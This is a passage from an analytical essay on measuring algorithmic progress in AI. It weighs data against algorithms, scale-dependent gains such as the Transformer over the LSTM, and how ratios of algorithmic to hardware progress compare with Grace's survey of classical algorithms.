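Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much of the progress came from data and how much from algorithms. Ho and colleagues found that most of the gain in language models came from more efficient use of data, but the result sometimes reversed when they made small changes to the fitting procedure. For algorithms alone to match the 13-month halving time of MIP solvers, data would have to supply 42 percent of total progress, measured in logarithms, if that progress is threefold a year, and 72 percent if it is tenfold. Epoch AI's reviewer thinks that data may account for most of the improvement, so algorithms in the strict sense may have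 improved no faster in machine learning than in optimisation.

Even if the classical record was a fair guide to progress in algorithms, it could still have produced a rate much too low for effective compute. A saving in training computation brings a powerful system closer whether it comes from algorithms or data, and neither Cotra nor Davidson had a separate term for better data.

### Gains that grow with scale

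Measured progress also depends on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared a Transformer with an LSTM and found that each tenfold increase in computation multiplied the Transformer's advantage by about 2.6. If that pattern continued, a developer who trained the same kind of Transformer every year, with five times as much computation as the year before, would nearly double its advantage over an LSTM each year. That would count as rapid algorithmic progress even if the developer used no new algorithms.

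The total gain from the older design to a modern one, extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, is more than 20,000-fold. Most of it comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and from the "Chinchilla" rebalancing, which trains a smaller model on more data for the same total computation. The other changes in the experiments helped by roughly the same small proportion at every scale. The gains at 10²³ FLOP average 2.23-fold a year.

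Epoch AI's reviewer doesn't treat this result as a replacement for the higher estimates. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, so the result at 10²³ is an extrapolation over at least five orders of magnitude. The experiments did not test post-training, and the allowance for better data comes from other studies. AI capabilities have also kept improving over the past year without much growth in training computation, which better data can explain more easily than scale.

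DeepSeek-V3 shows that efficient methods and large scale can go together. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours on chips that export controls had restricted, while the largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million chip-hours on more powerful ones. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that DeepSeek's most important innovations work best at large scale.

Classical algorithms can behave in the same way. In Sherry and Thompson's textbook sample, the median family improved more than four times as fast on the largest inputs as on the smallest. Hernandez and Brown used a fixed benchmark, AlexNet, which was small by later standards, so their method could not detect savings that appear only in much larger runs. This may be one reason measurements on image classifiers understated progress at the frontier.

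Other biases run in the opposite direction. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* notes that careful tuning of a model's training settings can look like algorithmic progress on a benchmark without helping the next generation of models. If many of the measured savings come from such tuning, three- or tenfold progress a year overstates how quickly the compute needed for a future system is falling.

If much of the gain comes from scale, a forecaster can't project the measured rate past a slowdown in the growth of computation. Crox partly allowed for such a slowdown. In his central scenario, the yearly growth of computation falls from fourfold to 2.5-fold by the early 2030s, and algorithmic progress falls from threefold to 2.25-fold. However, he attributed the fall in algorithmic progress to slower growth in the number of researchers.

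### The 2013 ratio in machine learning

Grace's survey gave no gain ratio for machine learning, but the newer data make it possible to calculate one. The ratio depends mainly on what counts as hardware. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, partly because chips have improved but mostly because developers have spent more. Price-performance, the computation that a dollar buys, has grown by only 35 to 60 percent a year. The table uses fivefold growth for total computation and 1.4-fold growth for price-performance.

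| Algorithmic progress per year | Ratio to growth of total computation | Ratio to growth of computation per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 2.23-fold | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 3-fold | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| 6-fold | 1.1 | 5.3 |
| 10-fold | 1.4 | 6.8 |

If algorithms improve threefold a year, the ratio of algorithmic to hardware progress is within Grace's range of 0.5 to 1 when hardware means total computation, but more than 3 when it means price-performance. Price-performance is closer to her usage, because she compared better algorithms with better hardware, and her solver data measure how much faster a program runs on an unchanged machine. Measuring hardware by the common 18-month doubling in speed gives a ratio of 2.4, also well outside her range. However, she did not fully separate hardware from spending, since the Go and factoring records include the effects of bigger budgets.

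On the closer reading, Grace's range doesn't hold for machine learning. Part of the difference comes from data, which contributed nothing to the solvers' progress. If data supplied half the logarithm of a threefold yearly gain, the ratio to price-performance would fall from 3.3 to about 1.6. That is close to the ratios for MIP and for Grötschel's production-planning model, but still above Grace's range.

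Total computation may still be the more useful comparison if experiments drive algorithmic progress, as Hanson's hypothesis allows. Whitfill and colleagues base their forecast on an extreme version of this idea, in which computation for experiments is the only input to algorithmic research. In their model, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency eventually becomes proportional to the growth rate of that computation. If experiments and training runs grow at the same pace, the ratio of these two rates is the gain ratio measured against total computation, and halving the growth of computation also halves the growth of the time horizon. When they add human researchers as an input, the reduction is still about 45 percent.

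A ratio with that meaning should stay fairly steady over time, but Hernandez and Brown's figures for effective compute between 2012 and 2018 give about 0.26, while the later ratio is 0.7. The difference may reflect the choice of task, since the earlier algorithmic gain comes from image classifiers and the later one from language models. But with this much variation, the agreement between recent data and Grace's range could easily be a coincidence.

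A forecaster who relied on the survey would have reached very different estimates depending on the denominator. If the denominator is price-performance growing 1.4-fold a year, Grace's range implies algorithmic progress of 1.18- to 1.4-fold a year, or halving times of roughly two to four years. Cotra's halving times of two to three and a half years fall almost entirely within that range. If the denominator is total computation growing fivefold a year, Grace's range implies progress of 2.2- to fivefold a year, which includes the threefold estimate from 2024 but not the later best guess of tenfold.
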